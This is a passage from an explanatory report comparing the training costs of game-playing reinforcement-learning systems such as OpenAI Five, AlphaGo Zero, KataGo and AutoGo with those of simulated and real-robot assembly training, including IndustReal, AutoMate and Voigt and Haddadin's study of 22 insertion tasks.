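By this estimate, repeating the training costs between a tenth and a fifth as much as developing it did. The extra spending during development went on older versions of the game, a smaller early network, and settings that the team tried and dropped. In the last days before the August 2018 tournament, for example, staff repeatedly changed the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, hoping for a sudden improvement. They later concluded that human intuition under time pressure was a poor way to choose the rate.

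OpenAI could not have saved this money by starting with Rerun, because it learned Rerun's design from the first run. Similarly, a firm that trains robots pays to work out the observations, rewards and settings on its first task, and later tasks can be much cheaper if the same ones still work. Rerun is evidence only for the easiest case, a second run at exactly the same task.

### Go: one skill at falling prices

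AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind presented in 2017, learned Go from the rules alone. Players take turns placing stones on a board with 361 points, and a game can last 250 to 300 moves, so there are far too many possible continuations for a computer to examine them all.

Dwarkesh Podcast's *Eric Jang*, a 2026 interview with a roboticist formerly at Google and 1X, goes through the method step by step. A network looks at a position and makes two predictions: the probability that each possible move is a good one, and the chance of winning. A search program then explores some of the continuations. At each position it follows the move a with the highest value of

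Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + N(a))

where Q(a) is the average predicted result of the continuations explored so far, P(a) is the network's probability for the move, N is the number of times the search has visited the position, and N(a) is the number of times it has tried the move. The constant c sets how adventurous the search is. A promising move that the search has hardly tried receives a large bonus, which shrinks as N(a) grows.

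After several hundred such explorations, the search usually finds a better move than the network would have chosen alone. Training then adjusts the network to predict the search's choice and the winner of the game. The next search starts from this stronger network and finds better moves again. The network therefore gets a correction for every move, whereas a method that learns only from the final result must determine which of several hundred moves mattered. The search requires a simulator that can jump to any position and try a move without consequences.

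DeepMind did not publish how many chips AlphaGo Zero used for self-play, but Dan Huang estimated the number in *How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?* (2018). The program played 4.9 million games in its three-day run. At an average of 211 moves per game and 0.4 seconds per move, that is about 115,000 hours of play. Each machine had four TPUs, Google's own chips for neural networks, so the run took 460,000 TPU-hours, or 6,380 TPUs for three days. At the 2018 rental price of $6.50 per TPU-hour, it would have cost about $3 million. The same method gives $35 million for a 40-day run with a larger network and 29 million games.

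Huang's calculation assumes that each machine played one game at a time. If the machines could play several at once, the run would have needed fewer chips. Modern Descartes' *AlphaGo Zero* estimates about 2,000 TPUs, which would reduce the cost of the three-day run to just under $1 million. Neither cost estimate includes salaries or earlier experiments.

Cheaper chips explain part of the later fall in price. In the interview, the host of the Dwarkesh Podcast puts AlphaGo Zero's training at 3 × 10^23 operations, probably referring to the 40-day run. At the speed and price used above, this would take about 208,000 H100-hours and cost roughly $420,000. The same training cost $35 million at Huang's 2018 prices, so it would be about 80 times cheaper without any improvement in the method, although errors in either estimate could change that ratio considerably.

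Improvements in the method reduced the price further. Facebook's ELF OpenGo, a reproduction of DeepMind's approach, used 2,000 GPUs for more than a week, according to *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, from the trading firm Jane Street. David Wu, who worked at the firm, began KataGo as a personal project. It reached ELF OpenGo's strength in 19 days with about a fiftieth of the computing, according to Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run*. Jang puts the reduction at 40-fold. A fortieth of Huang's 460,000 TPU-hours is 11,500 chip-hours, so KataGo's training would have cost roughly $23,000 at $2 an hour.

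Wu got this saving from many small changes. KataGo searched most moves briefly and a minority thoroughly. The brief searches let it finish more games, which gave the network more results for learning to predict the winner, while the thorough searches supplied better examples of good moves. The network also learned to predict more than the winner, including the final score and which player would own each point on the board, so each game provided far more information than a win or a loss. Wu also had the network combine information from the whole board, so that a fight in one corner could affect its evaluation of another.

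Some of these ideas would work in other games, while others rely on knowledge of Go. KataGo learned without human games, but a person who understood Go decided what it should predict. A good deal of skilled work therefore went into reducing the computing it needed, much as the cheap plug policy depended on an approach and alignment sequence designed by engineers.

### AutoGo and the advantage of coming later

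Jang's own program, AutoGo, brought the price down again in 2026. The cloud-computing company Prime Intellect donated about $10,000 of computing. Jang told the Dwarkesh Podcast that about $4,000 of it went on exploratory work and $3,000 on the final training run. Jang reports in the project's public code repository, *AutoGo*, that the best model won 77% of its games against a current KataGo release. An AI coding agent wrote and ran many of the experiments under Jang's direction, which reduced the human work, but the budget excludes Jang's time.

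Unlike AlphaGo Zero, AutoGo had a strong program to learn from. Jang trained the published model against KataGo, which somebody else had already paid to develop, so the $3,000 doesn't reflect the cost of learning Go from nothing. The training method, called *best response*, keeps the opponent fixed while the new program learns to beat it. At the time of the interview, in May 2026, Jang was still checking whether the same system could learn from the rules alone.

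Training against KataGo also makes the 77% harder to interpret. A program that practises against one opponent may learn that opponent's weaknesses and could do less well against others of equal strength. The result also depends on how long each program may search before it moves. AutoGo is good evidence that a few thousand dollars can now produce a very strong Go program, but weaker evidence that AutoGo plays better than KataGo in general.

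| Program | What it learned from | Computing | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, three days | Self-play | 460,000 TPU-hours, estimated | $3 million at 2018 prices |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | Self-play | 29 million games with a larger network | $35 million at 2018 prices |
| KataGo | Self-play, with help from knowledge of Go | About 11,500 chip-hours, estimated | $23,000 at $2 an hour |
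| AutoGo | Games against KataGo | Donated GPUs | $3,000, plus $4,000 for exploration |

In the interview, Jang argues that the first group to do something always needs far more computing than those who follow, because it cares mainly about making it work at all. Later groups can copy successful choices, learn from existing programs and skip precautions that proved unnecessary. Jang found that several of KataGo's refinements made little difference once the new program had a strong opponent from the start. Practice on a small 9-by-9 board was still worthwhile, because it took little computing to teach the network how games end.

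This matches the experience with Rerun, where a second attempt at a known task cost a fraction of the first. In both cases the task stayed the same, which a manufacturer cannot count on. The rules of Go did not change between 2017 and 2026, so every improvement by one group was useful to the next. A new connector may have little in common with the last one, even if the same robot inserts both.

### Why games repay this spending

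OpenAI Five and the Go programs trained on the same games they were built to play, so nothing was lost in moving from training to real matches. A simulated insertion task, by contrast, only approximates the real one.

The simulator was also easy to copy. Tens of thousands of processor cores together played 45,000 years of Dota in ten months, which no single machine could have done. In contrast, the robot that practised the plug task for three hours had time for about 1,200 attempts at most. OpenAI acknowledged that needing so much experience can make the method impractical outside games and simulation. It was more hopeful about training robots in simulation, and used the same training platform for the robot hand that later manipulated a Rubik's Cube.

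The Dota method needed abundant experience because it used experience wastefully. In tests by Berner and colleagues, using each recording two or three times instead of once could halve the speed of training, and using it eight times could prevent the program from learning to play competently. Recordings only a few minutes out of date also slowed training significantly. A robot that makes one attempt every nine seconds cannot produce fresh data fast enough for this method.

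Losing a game during training costs nothing beyond the computing. A beginner's policy can lose millions of games of Go without breaking a part or stopping a production line, and nobody has to reset the board. After training, OpenAI Five lost about 0.6% of its public games, and those losses did no harm either. The same rate on a production run of 100,000 units would mean 600 failures, or $3,000 at the $5 per failure assumed in the break-even example. The public games, played by volunteers, also tested the policy more thoroughly than most robot experiments do.

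One trained agent can play any number of matches, but OpenAI retired OpenAI Five within days of the win. Even at the low estimate of $3.6 million, the computing therefore cost about $500 for each public game. Any return on the project came as research and publicity. KataGo is a better example of spreading the cost of training over many users. Wu released it to the public, and it became one of the more popular programs for playing and analysing games. Each additional user needs only a computer to run it. A trained insertion policy is just as easy to copy, but a copy is useful only in another robot cell that handles the same connector or one that is similar enough.

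## OpenAI's Rubik's Cube hand and the fall in the cost of simulated training

OpenAI used its Dota 2 training platform to teach a robot hand to solve a Rubik's Cube, as described in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019). OpenAI trained the policy only in simulation, on a cluster that would cost roughly $300,000 a month at the prices used above. By 2025, a single graphics card could train some robot policies in 15 minutes for less than a dollar. Engineers still have to model the parts, design the reward and correct for differences between the simulator and the real robot, and this work now costs far more than the computing.

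### What the hand could do

The hand had five fingers and 20 motor-driven joints. Ordinary software worked out which moves would solve the cube, and the policy only had to carry them out by turning the top face or flipping the cube to bring another face to the top. Three cameras located the cube, a motion-capture system tracked the fingertips, and in most tests sensors inside the cube measured the angles of its faces.

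Training ran for several months on 64 of NVIDIA's V100 GPUs and 920 machines with 32 processor cores each. The policy trained on about 13,000 years of simulated experience, compared with 45,000 for OpenAI Five. At one cent per core-hour, the processor cores would cost about $212,000 a month. The GPUs would add at most $92,000 a month, based on the $2 per hour assumed for a much faster H100. Four months of training would cost up to $1.2 million, excluding the separate network that located the cube in the camera images.

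Akkaya and colleagues tested each policy ten times on one scramble that required 26 face rotations and 17 flips. They also counted how often the hand completed at least half of these 43 moves, which corresponds to solving an easier scramble that needs 15 rotations.

| Training and sensing | Easier cube | Hard cube |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-tuned simulation, about two weeks | 0% | 0% |
| Automatically varied simulation, about two weeks | 0% | 0% |
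| Automatically varied simulation, several months | 60% | 20% |
| Same policy, with cameras instead of sensors in the cube | 20% | 0% |

A 20% chance of completing 43 moves in a row corresponds to about 96% reliability per move, if failures are independent. Even small failure rates compound quickly over a long task, and the same problem affects a robot that assembles a product in many steps.

### Varying the simulator

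OpenAI prepared the policy for differences between the simulated and real hands by using *domain randomization*, the random variation between trials described earlier for simulated peg insertion. The team varied friction, weight, delays and sensor errors, as well as lighting and colours for networks that use images.

Without randomization, the network that located the cube misjudged its orientation by an average of 4.0° in simulation and 128.8° on real images, where it was therefore useless. With randomization, the average errors were 6.5° in simulation and 7.8° on real images.

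Engineers normally choose the range for each property by hand, test the policy on the robot and adjust the ranges. OpenAI's *automatic domain randomization* replaced much of this tuning. The program draws each property λᵢ at random between a lower and an upper limit:

λᵢ ~ U(φᵢᴸ, φᵢᴴ)

Both limits start at the same value, which is based on measurements of the real robot. From time to time, the program sets one property to one of its limits and records how well the policy performs. If the average result is above a chosen threshold, the program moves that limit outward by a fixed step, and if the average is below a second, lower threshold, it moves the limit inward. As a result, the training gets harder only as the policy improves.

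By the end of training, the simulated cube's width ranged from 49 to 66 mm and gravity from 6 to 14 m/s² (the real value is about 9.8). No fixed way of moving the fingers works well across such a range, but the policy had a memory and could adjust to the conditions of each trial. In simulation, its first flip took about 5.6 seconds and later ones about 4.

OpenAI compared the two kinds of randomization on a simpler task, in which the hand turned a plain block to as many as 50 target orientations in a row. Two policies each trained for about 14 days with the same amount of computing power. The policy with manually chosen ranges averaged 42.5 successes in simulation but only 2.7 on the real hand. The policy with automatic ranges averaged 40.5 in simulation and 13.3 on the real hand. The exact numbers are uncertain because each policy had only ten real trials, but a good score in simulation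 was clearly poor evidence that a policy would work on the robot.

### Thousands of robots on one GPU

As with OpenAI Five, the hand's simulator ran on CPU cores and had to exchange data with a neural network on GPUs at every step. NVIDIA researchers moved the physics onto the GPU as well in *Isaac Gym* (Makoviychuk, Wawrzyniak and colleagues, 2021).

A GPU is good at doing the same calculation on many numbers at once, so the simulator can store thousands of copies of a robot in one table of positions and speeds and calculate the next step for all of them together. The network reads this table directly from the GPU's memory. Makoviychuk and colleagues report that training was 100 to 1,000 times faster than with the conventional arrangement. NVIDIA sells the GPUs, so it has an interest in such comparisons, but later results from other groups also show very short training times.

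Part of the cost of the Rubik's Cube training came from the difficulty of the task, not the slow simulator. According to NVIDIA's *Introducing Isaac Gym RL for Robotics*, OpenAI's earlier block-turning policy needed 6,144 processor cores and 8 GPUs for close to 30 hours. That would cost about $2,300 at the prices used above. In *DeXtreme* (Handa, Allshire and colleagues, 2022), NVIDIA trained a similar block-turning policy in Isaac Gym and transferred it to a different robot hand from OpenAI's. This showed that GPU simulation could produce skilful finger movements on a real hand, but turning a cube to a target orientation is much easier than solving a Rubik's Cube.

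*Isaac Lab*, the 2025 paper on a newer NVIDIA simulator, credits Isaac Gym with cutting training times from days to hours. Some policies now train in minutes. In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Amazon trained two models of humanoid robot to walk, using one RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card. The training included rough ground, varying friction and weight, and repeated pushes. Fifteen minutes would cost 13 cents at the $0.51 per GPU-hour assumed earlier for the plug policy, or 50 cents at the H100 rate of $2 per hour.

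Some of the speed came from a change in the training method. OpenAI Five learned more slowly when its training program reused recordings. Seo and colleagues used methods related to the Q-value approach, which can learn from old recordings repeatedly. Reusing recordings helps when the simulator is the slowest part of the system, as it often was when simulating rough ground.

Other recent results are similar. *Squint* (2026) took under 15 minutes on an older gaming card to train policies that work from camera images. A four-legged robot in *Towards Reinforcement Learning for Space Robotics* (2026) could cross varied terrain, including an indoor imitation of the moon's surface, after less than 20 minutes of training. Manipulation can take longer. The hammering policy in *Manipulate as Human* (2025) needed 11 hours on one card with 2,048 simulated robots, and that card time would cost between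 $6 and $22.

These prices cover one training run. Seo and colleagues point out that developers usually train a policy, try it on the robot, find a flaw in the simulator, fix it and train again. A hundred rounds of their 15-minute training would cost $13 to $50 in computing, but an engineer would still have to test the robot and diagnose the problem each time.

### IndustReal: insertion learned in simulation

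Assembly was slower to benefit because contact between close-fitting parts is hard to simulate. A pair of detailed parts can touch at 1,000 to 10,000 points, and the simulator has to calculate the forces at all of them. *Factory* (Narang, Storey and colleagues, 2022) made this fast enough for training, simulating 1,000 nuts and bolts at once in real time or faster.

*IndustReal* (Tang, Lin and colleagues, 2023) used this simulator to train policies for pegs and gears, then ran them on a real research arm without further training. The clearances were 0.5 to 0.6 mm, larger than the 0.2 to 0.4 mm of the plug task described earlier. The arm had a camera but no separate force sensor.

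The first insertion policies succeeded in only about 12% of simulated trials. Three changes to the training raised this to 88.6% for pegs:

- **Ignoring impossible physics.** Simulated parts sometimes overlap, so a policy can learn to push a peg through solid material. The program discarded attempts with overlaps deeper than 1 mm and gave less weight to the others as the overlap grew. Without both measures, success stayed below 40%.
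- **A better measure of progress.** The reward compared 1,000 points on the peg's surface with the surface of a correctly inserted peg. Three other ways of measuring distance gave success rates of 1.8%, 15.4% and 54.2%.
- **A different order of practice.** Training that began with partly inserted pegs and slowly raised them reached 32.4%, which was worse than the 66.8% without any such schedule. The successful version included high and low starting positions from the beginning and gradually removed the easiest ones.

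In the real-world insertion tests, people placed the part in the gripper. In the full sequence, the robot also had to find the part, pick it up and carry it to the socket.

| Parts | Insertion only | Full sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Pegs | 46 of 60 | 48 of 60 |
| Gears | 37 of 40 | 39 of 40 |
| Electrical plugs, not used in training | 17 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Total | 100 of 120 (83%) | 107 of 120 (89%) |

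The full sequence probably went better because the insertion tests started from larger errors. Most failures occurred when a part slipped in the gripper or wedged at an angle in its hole. Tang, Lin and colleagues suggest a stronger gripper to address the slipping, so a better policy may not be the cheapest solution.

They do not report how many GPU-hours the policies took. Each of the three networks that recognized parts in camera images took about 7.5 hours to train on one GPU, so training all three would cost roughly $11 at $0.51 per hour. *Move from grasping to constrained motion*, a tutorial from the chip designer Arm, gives a rough idea of how long a policy takes to train: up to one hour for a peg-insertion task in Isaac Lab on a DGX Spark, a small desktop computer from NVIDIA. The tutorial's policy ran only in simulation.

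### From a few parts to a hundred

*AutoMate* (Tang, Akinola and colleagues, 2024) tested whether one training procedure could handle many different shapes by training a separate policy for each of 100 pairs of parts. IndustReal's method, which had succeeded with pegs and gears, averaged only a 38% success rate in simulation on these more varied parts.

AutoMate generated demonstrations without a person. Taking two parts apart is easier than putting them together, so a simulated robot pulled each pair apart and the program reversed the path. During training, the policy received extra reward for staying close to one of 100 such paths. Average success rose to 81.5%. On the real robot, the policies for 20 of the pairs succeeded in 86.5% of 200 trials, compared with 90.7% in simulation.

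The researchers also trained a single policy to handle all 20 pairs, first by having it copy the separate policies and then by giving it further practice. It received a description of each part's shape and succeeded in 84.5% of real trials. A factory could use such a policy to switch among those 20 products without retraining, but the test does not show how it would handle a new one.

Later systems address some of the remaining failures. The policies in *FORGE* (Noseworthy, Tang and colleagues, 2024) keep within a set force limit and predict whether an attempt has succeeded. They inserted snap-fit connectors and assembled planetary gears, a task that included threading a nut. *SPARR* (2026) adds corrections to a policy trained in simulation. Learning those corrections on the real robot uses some of the robot time that simulation was meant to save.

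### Where the cost went

Building the simulated object can take considerable work. OpenAI's virtual Rubik's Cube had 26 pieces and 66 possible directions of movement. The first version jammed too easily, so the engineers bevelled the edges of every piece. They also added tendons and pulleys to the simulated hand because its finger joints did not bend in the same order as the real ones.

Industrial parts usually come with a digital model, but the model may not be ready for training. Most of the part models AutoMate started with overlapped when assembled. The researchers used software to move the surfaces apart until each pair had a clearance of 1 mm. They then 3D-printed the real parts, whereas a manufacturer cannot change its connector to suit the simulator.

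Friction caused a different problem for IndustReal. The policy commanded small movements, and friction in the real arm's joints stopped it slightly short each time. If the next movement starts from the arm's actual position, the error never disappears. The researchers instead added each movement to the previous target:

new target = previous target + movement

The commands then accumulate until the arm overcomes the friction. This correction reduced the final error to about 2 mm. It took only one or two lines of code, though finding the cause probably took far longer than writing them.

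Parts that bend remain difficult for simulated training. Tang, Lin and colleagues warn that simulators may not be accurate or fast enough to train a robot to fit elastic cables onto pulleys. The snap-fit connectors in *FORGE* are partial evidence against Voigt and Haddadin's objection that rigid-body simulation fails for real components, but a snap-fit bends far less than a cable.

Wear and repairs can also make a simulation out of date. OpenAI had to strengthen parts of the hand that kept breaking. When the team ran an old block-turning policy on the modified hand, its average number of successes fell from 18.8 to 4.0. Automatic randomization can help a policy cope with such changes. In simulation, the Rubik's Cube policy partly adapted when the researchers disabled a finger joint, but never regained its full performance.

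Published figures for engineering time are rare. Akkaya and colleagues say their earlier block-turning result took "multiple months of iterative manual tuning". If that meant one engineer for three months, or about 500 hours, it would cost $75,000 at the $150 per hour assumed earlier for robot programming. The same money would pay for 147,000 GPU hours at $0.51 each. Automatic randomization replaced much of this tuning with computing. That was expensive in 2019 but is worthwhile at recent prices.

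For a factory, the relevant figure is the engineering time for each new part. The break-even example allowed $3,000 per changeover, which pays for 20 hours of an engineer's time and almost nothing else. In those hours, the engineer would have to build the digital model, run the training and test the result on the robot. Twenty hours might be enough if the standard procedure works without changes. In AutoMate, however, 20 of the 100 pairs stayed below about 80% success even in simulation, so perhaps one new part in five would need extra work.

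Failures would cost even more. If each failure cost $5, AutoMate's real-world failure rate of 13.5% would add $67,500 to a run of 100,000 units, while the trained cell saved only $12,000 per changeover. A robot that detected a failed insertion and tried again would avoid some of that cost, provided the first attempt had not damaged the part and the line could wait for the second.

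## Twenty-two insertion tasks learned on real robots

Voigt and Haddadin spent about two years measuring how well robots learn insertion when they practise only on real hardware, and published the results in November 2026. With 500 attempts per training run, standard deep RL mastered only a few of 22 insertion tasks. A simpler learning method, in which engineers fixed the structure of the motion and the robot tuned 33 numbers, solved all 22 in under an hour each. The comparison favoured the simpler method in several ways, but probably not by enough to explain the whole gap.

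### The tasks and the trials

Each of 22 identical Franka Emika arms worked on a single task. The parts to be inserted included USB and HDMI plugs, mains plugs from several countries, padlock keys, hex keys, socket-wrench fittings and a 3D-printed ellipsoid. Clearances ranged from less than 0.1 mm to 1 mm. A rigid fixture held the target, the gripper already held the part, and an engineer had shown the arm the final position by guiding it there by hand. The robots used no cameras and estimated contact forces from torque sensors in their joints.

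A trial lasted at most five seconds and succeeded if the gripper came within 2 mm of the final position. At each step, the deep RL policies received the reward

r = 100 × (previous distance to the goal − current distance)

with a bonus of 25 for success.

Voigt and Haddadin report results for two common algorithms. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is the method that trained OpenAI Five. Soft actor-critic (SAC) estimates Q-values from stored trials and also rewards the policy for keeping its actions varied, so that it goes on exploring. Each algorithm had three runs of 500 trials on every task in each of seven set-ups:

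22 tasks × 2 algorithms × 7 set-ups × 3 runs × 500 trials = 462,000 trials

A third algorithm almost never succeeded, and its trials bring the total to 693,000.

### Adding physical knowledge step by step

The seven set-ups differed in how much knowledge of physics the engineers built in and in whether the policy commanded forces or speeds. Even the most basic set-up included standard software that compensates for the arm's weight, because the arm would collapse without it. The study's levels start at II because level I, which would have used camera images, was not tested.

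| Level | What the engineers added | Success, commanding force | Success, commanding speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| II | Weight compensation only; the policy controls seven joints | 5.7% | 0.9% |
| III | Conversion from joint angles to the gripper's position and direction | 7.5% | 1.4% |
| IV | A suitable scale of force or speed for each direction, chosen for each task | 27.0% | 29.1% |
| V | Less random variation as successes accumulate | Not fully tested, too destructive | 46.2% |

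At level II, a policy must learn which combination of seven joint movements pushes a plug straight down. Level III makes "down" a single command. Level IV makes the useful commands stronger and the others weaker. At level V, the program multiplies the random variation in the policy's actions by 1 − 0.01n after n successes, so it halves the variation after 50 successes and removes it after 100.

These averages use whichever algorithm did better on each task. At level V, PPO alone averaged 37.4% and SAC alone 40.2%. Taking the best deep RL result for each task from any level raises the average only to 54%.

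The average also conceals large differences between tasks:

| Task | Level II, force | Level IV, force | Level V, speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ellipsoid | 66.3% | 99.3% | 100% |
| Large 12-point socket (size 36) | 23.0% | 15.7% | 100% |
| USB-A plug | 1.7% | 82.0% | 23.0% |
| USB-C plug | 0.0% | 1.7% | 1.0% |

The ellipsoid has a simple, rotationally symmetric shape and goes in with little resistance. Deep RL learned to insert it in most set-ups that controlled force, even with almost no built-in knowledge. The large socket required all the built-in knowledge that level V provides. USB-C combines bending, friction and a tight fit, and the best deep RL result on it in any set-up was 13%. Deep RL did much better on USB-A when the policy commanded force directly, so choosing the right kind of command can matter more than adding another level.

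Five engineers scored each task for pressure, bending, tightness of fit, clamping and friction. Success tended to fall as friction rose, and usually as bending rose, but no single score predicted how hard a task would be. The shape of a part was also a poor guide to difficulty. Deep RL reached 83% success on one hex key but never exceeded 0.7% on another that was only slightly larger. Some of that difference may be chance, since each set-up had only three runs. Even so, a training recipe that works for one part in a factory may not work for a similar-looking one.

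Deep RL's weakness in this study was reliability. Where it succeeded, it was often about as fast as the structured method. On USB-A, its best policy made 1.08 insertions per second, and the structured method made 1.12.

### Thirty-three numbers instead of a neural network

In the structured method, which Voigt and Haddadin call the Tactile Skill, engineers divide every insertion into three phases. The robot then searches, without a neural network, for the parameter values that make those phases work on a particular part.

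1. In the approach, four numbers set how far the part starts from the taught position, by up to 5 mm sideways and about 10 degrees of tilt.
2. In the contact phase, four numbers set the speed and acceleration of the downward movement and how stiffly the arm holds its position and angle.
3. In the insertion, 25 numbers set the arm's speeds, its stiffness in six directions, and an extra force that combines a steady push with a wiggle.

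In each direction that wiggles, the extra force at time t is

F(t) = A · sin(2πft + φ) + F₀

where A is the strength of the wiggle, f its frequency, φ its timing and F₀ the steady push. Stiffness works like a spring. At the highest setting, 2,000 newtons per metre, a part that is 1 mm off its path meets a correcting force of only 2 newtons. A poor choice of numbers is therefore less likely to break something than a poor neural network that commands large forces directly.

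A search program proposes all 33 numbers at once, and the robot tries them. The score for a successful trial is the time it took, and the score for a failed one is five seconds. After every ten trials, the program updates its estimate of which combinations work and filters out proposals that will probably fail. A run takes 160 trials. Working combinations can be rare. With one padlock key, only 3% of the trials during learning succeeded, compared with 55% for a Chinese-standard mains plug.

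Engineers can also tell what the learned parameters do, unlike the weights of a neural network. The steady downward push most affected whether an insertion succeeded, and the speed at first contact most affected how long it took.

The method resembles the spiral search that the two hired vendors tuned by hand in the tests by Luo and colleagues. The Tactile Skill automates that tuning, so it is trained for each task, but it has far less to learn than a deep RL agent.

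### What one training run cost

Voigt and Haddadin measured electricity use and recorded the hours spent on each part of the project. The table combines their figures with costs of $0.20 per kilowatt-hour for electricity, $3 per hour for a robot (derived below) and $150 per hour for an engineer (assumed earlier).

| Per training run | Deep RL | Tactile Skill |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 500 | 160 |
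| Electricity | 435 kJ (0.12 kWh), 2.4 cents | 129 kJ (0.04 kWh), 0.7 cents |
| Robot time, estimated from project totals | 11 hours, $32 | 22 minutes, $1 |
| Restarts, repairs and record-keeping | 20 minutes, $51 | 25 minutes, $63 |
| Damaged parts | Up to about one in every two runs | None beyond normal wear |

Computing cost almost nothing, and one consumer graphics card trained the networks for all 22 robots. Training and running a network used about 8% of the electricity in a deep RL run, while the arm, its controller and an ordinary PC used the rest.

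The electricity figures appear to cover only the time when the arm was moving. The arm and controller drew a measured 200 watts, so the figures correspond to about two seconds per trial. The project's records list some 15,000 hours for the 693,000 deep RL trials, or 78 seconds each. Most of that time was probably spent returning the arm to the start, updating the network and repeating spoiled runs. Even if all the equipment had drawn full power throughout, the electricity for one run would have cost less than a dollar.

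Breakage was a more serious problem. In the set-up that scaled up the commanded forces (level IV), PPO damaged or destroyed 31 objects and SAC 26, each over 66 runs. The robots crushed an HDMI plug, broke a key and fractured a gripper mount. More built-in knowledge thus raised both the success rate and the damage. When the researchers found a damaged part, they discarded and repeated every trial since the last inspection.

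The table leaves out preparation, which took about 755 hours for deep RL and 767 for the Tactile Skill, mostly for software. Setting up the robots and their shared systems took another 1,890 hours. A firm that bought working software would avoid much of this work, but one that had to develop its own would spend far more on it than on the training runs.

### Four assembly jobs

Voigt and Haddadin then tried the Tactile Skill on four jobs from German manufacturers, where people did most of the work by hand. A person guided the arm to each position for grasping, carrying and placing parts, and the robot learned only the steps that involved difficult contact. Each kind of step took 5 to 30 minutes to learn.

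| Job | Contact steps | Positions taught by hand | Learning time | Robot | Person | Runs completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper for a bottling line | 17 | 172, in 8 hours | 3 hours | 4 min 20 s | 1 min 5 s | 50 of 50 |
| Bus module with springs | 9 | 29, in 90 minutes | 100 minutes | 1 min 15 s | 20 s | 49 of 50 |
| Control-cabinet modules | 23 | 18, in 1 hour | 1 hour | 5 min 50 s | 1 min 20 s | 50 of 50 |
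| Test of hydraulic couplings | 2 | 6, in 15 minutes | 20 minutes | 15 s | 5 s | 100 of 100 |

These were real products that were difficult to work with. The pins in the control-cabinet modules bend permanently under a sideways force of a few newtons, and a badly held spring in the bus module can fly several metres.

Setup took between 15 minutes and two days. At $150 an hour, that is about $40 to $2,400 of an engineer's time, less than the $3,000 per changeover assumed for the trained cell in the break-even example. Most of the manual work in the largest job was ordinary programming of positions, which better learning would not have shortened.

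The robot recognized failed steps from the forces it measured and tried again, so some insertions in a completed run may have taken more than one attempt. The cycle times include these retries. The 50 runs without a failure are good evidence that the method works outside the laboratory benchmark, but they are too few to establish production reliability. By the rule of thumb given earlier, they show only that the failure rate is probably below 6%. A control-cabinet cell running around the clock would complete about 247 assemblies a day, so it could still have up to about 15 failures a day.

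### From a $60,000 robot to $12 an hour

Voigt and Haddadin estimate the system's price at $60,000, of which $40,000 pays for the arm and basic equipment and $20,000 for setup. They assume a working life of 20,000 hours, or a little over two years of continuous operation, and a robot that works at a quarter of a person's speed:

$60,000 ÷ 20,000 hours = $3 per robot hour

$3 ÷ 0.25 = $12 for as much work as a person does in an hour

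They estimated this at 20–39% of an assembly worker's wage in the high-wage countries they examined, and below the minimum wage in Germany and Switzerland. The estimate leaves out costs, such as custom tooling and full integration into a production line, that the final break-even calculation has to include.

The claim that the system can produce 150–200% of a person's daily output comes from a similar calculation. The robot works three eight-hour shifts while the person works one, and Voigt and Haddadin assume two arms, each at 25–33% of human speed:

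2 arms × 3 shifts × 0.25 = 150%

2 arms × 3 shifts × 0.33 = 200%

The trials used one arm. The projection assumes that a second arm would double the output without getting in the first one's way, and that neither would stop for repairs or missing parts. The control-cabinet job was slightly slower than the stated range, at 23% of the measured human speed. At that speed, the work a person does in an hour would cost about $13, and two arms would produce 137% of a person's daily output.

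With two arms each working at 25–33% of human speed, a firm would have to run the cell for about 12 to 16 hours a day to match one person's shift. Whether the cell pays therefore depends on running it for long hours with little supervision. That requires a reliable policy, since one that fails half the time would need a person beside it all day.

### How fair was the comparison?

The 100% for the Tactile Skill and the 46.2% for deep RL measure different things. Voigt and Haddadin counted a task as solved if the robot succeeded three times in a row with the same 33 numbers. A set of numbers that works 70% of the time would pass this test about one time in three. By this standard, 207 of 211 learning runs found a solution, and most runs for each task succeeded.

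Deep RL had to meet a stricter standard. Its score is the share of successes in the last 100 trials of each run, while the policy was still learning and, in most set-ups, still varying its actions at random. Random variation makes tight insertions especially hard, so Luo and colleagues removed it from their own system. A separate test of the finished policies might have given somewhat higher scores, but hardly enough to turn the 1% on USB-C into a good result. The industrial runs are much stronger evidence for the Tactile Skill than three successes in a row.

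Voigt and Haddadin also had a stake in the result. Haddadin invented the Franka robot, which the paper lists as a potential conflict of interest, and both had worked on the winning method for years. *Multi-Level Structure vs. End-to-End-Learning in High-Performance Tactile Robotic Manipulation* (Voigt, Johannsmeier and Haddadin, 2021) introduced an earlier version of the search program and tested it against deep RL on a key and lock. *A process-centric manipulation taxonomy* (Johannsmeier, Schneider and colleagues) developed the wider framework using experts' descriptions of industrial processes and tested it on 28 skills. For deep RL, Voigt and Haddadin used widely available algorithms with mostly standard settings.

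They answer part of this concern by pointing out that PPO and SAC are the most common choices in robotics, and that experts adjusted the scale of the actions for every task. They concede that another structured method might do better than theirs. Some evidence for their general approach comes from teams that had no reason to favour the Tactile Skill, in a 2026 competition in cable handling and insertion held by the robotics company Intrinsic. According to Intrinsic's *About the challenge*, teams trained their systems in simulation and the finalists ran them on a real robot cell. Voigt and Haddadin report that nine of the ten best teams combined learned vision with conventional force-controlled insertion.

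#### Too few trials?

Five hundred trials of at most five seconds each add up to less than 42 minutes of movement, far less than deep RL usually needs. There were 462,000 trials in total, but every run started from scratch, so none learned from the trials in other runs.

Voigt and Haddadin reply that more trials cannot supply information missing from the policy's inputs, such as how a plastic housing bends. The plug experiment by Stranghöner and colleagues gives this argument some support, because plain deep RL still succeeded only 5% of the time after three hours of practice.

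Simulation makes much more practice feasible. *AlphaNIST*, a project from October 2026, trained one policy on twenty assembly tasks with a reward only for success and no human demonstrations. Some training attempts started with the parts partly assembled, so the policy could practise the final steps before it could do the whole job. In *WireCraft* (2026), a set of simulated cable tasks, PPO inserted each type of connector in at least 92% of trials when it received exact information about the scene. When it received camera images instead, its success rate on a DisplayPort plug fell to 3%.

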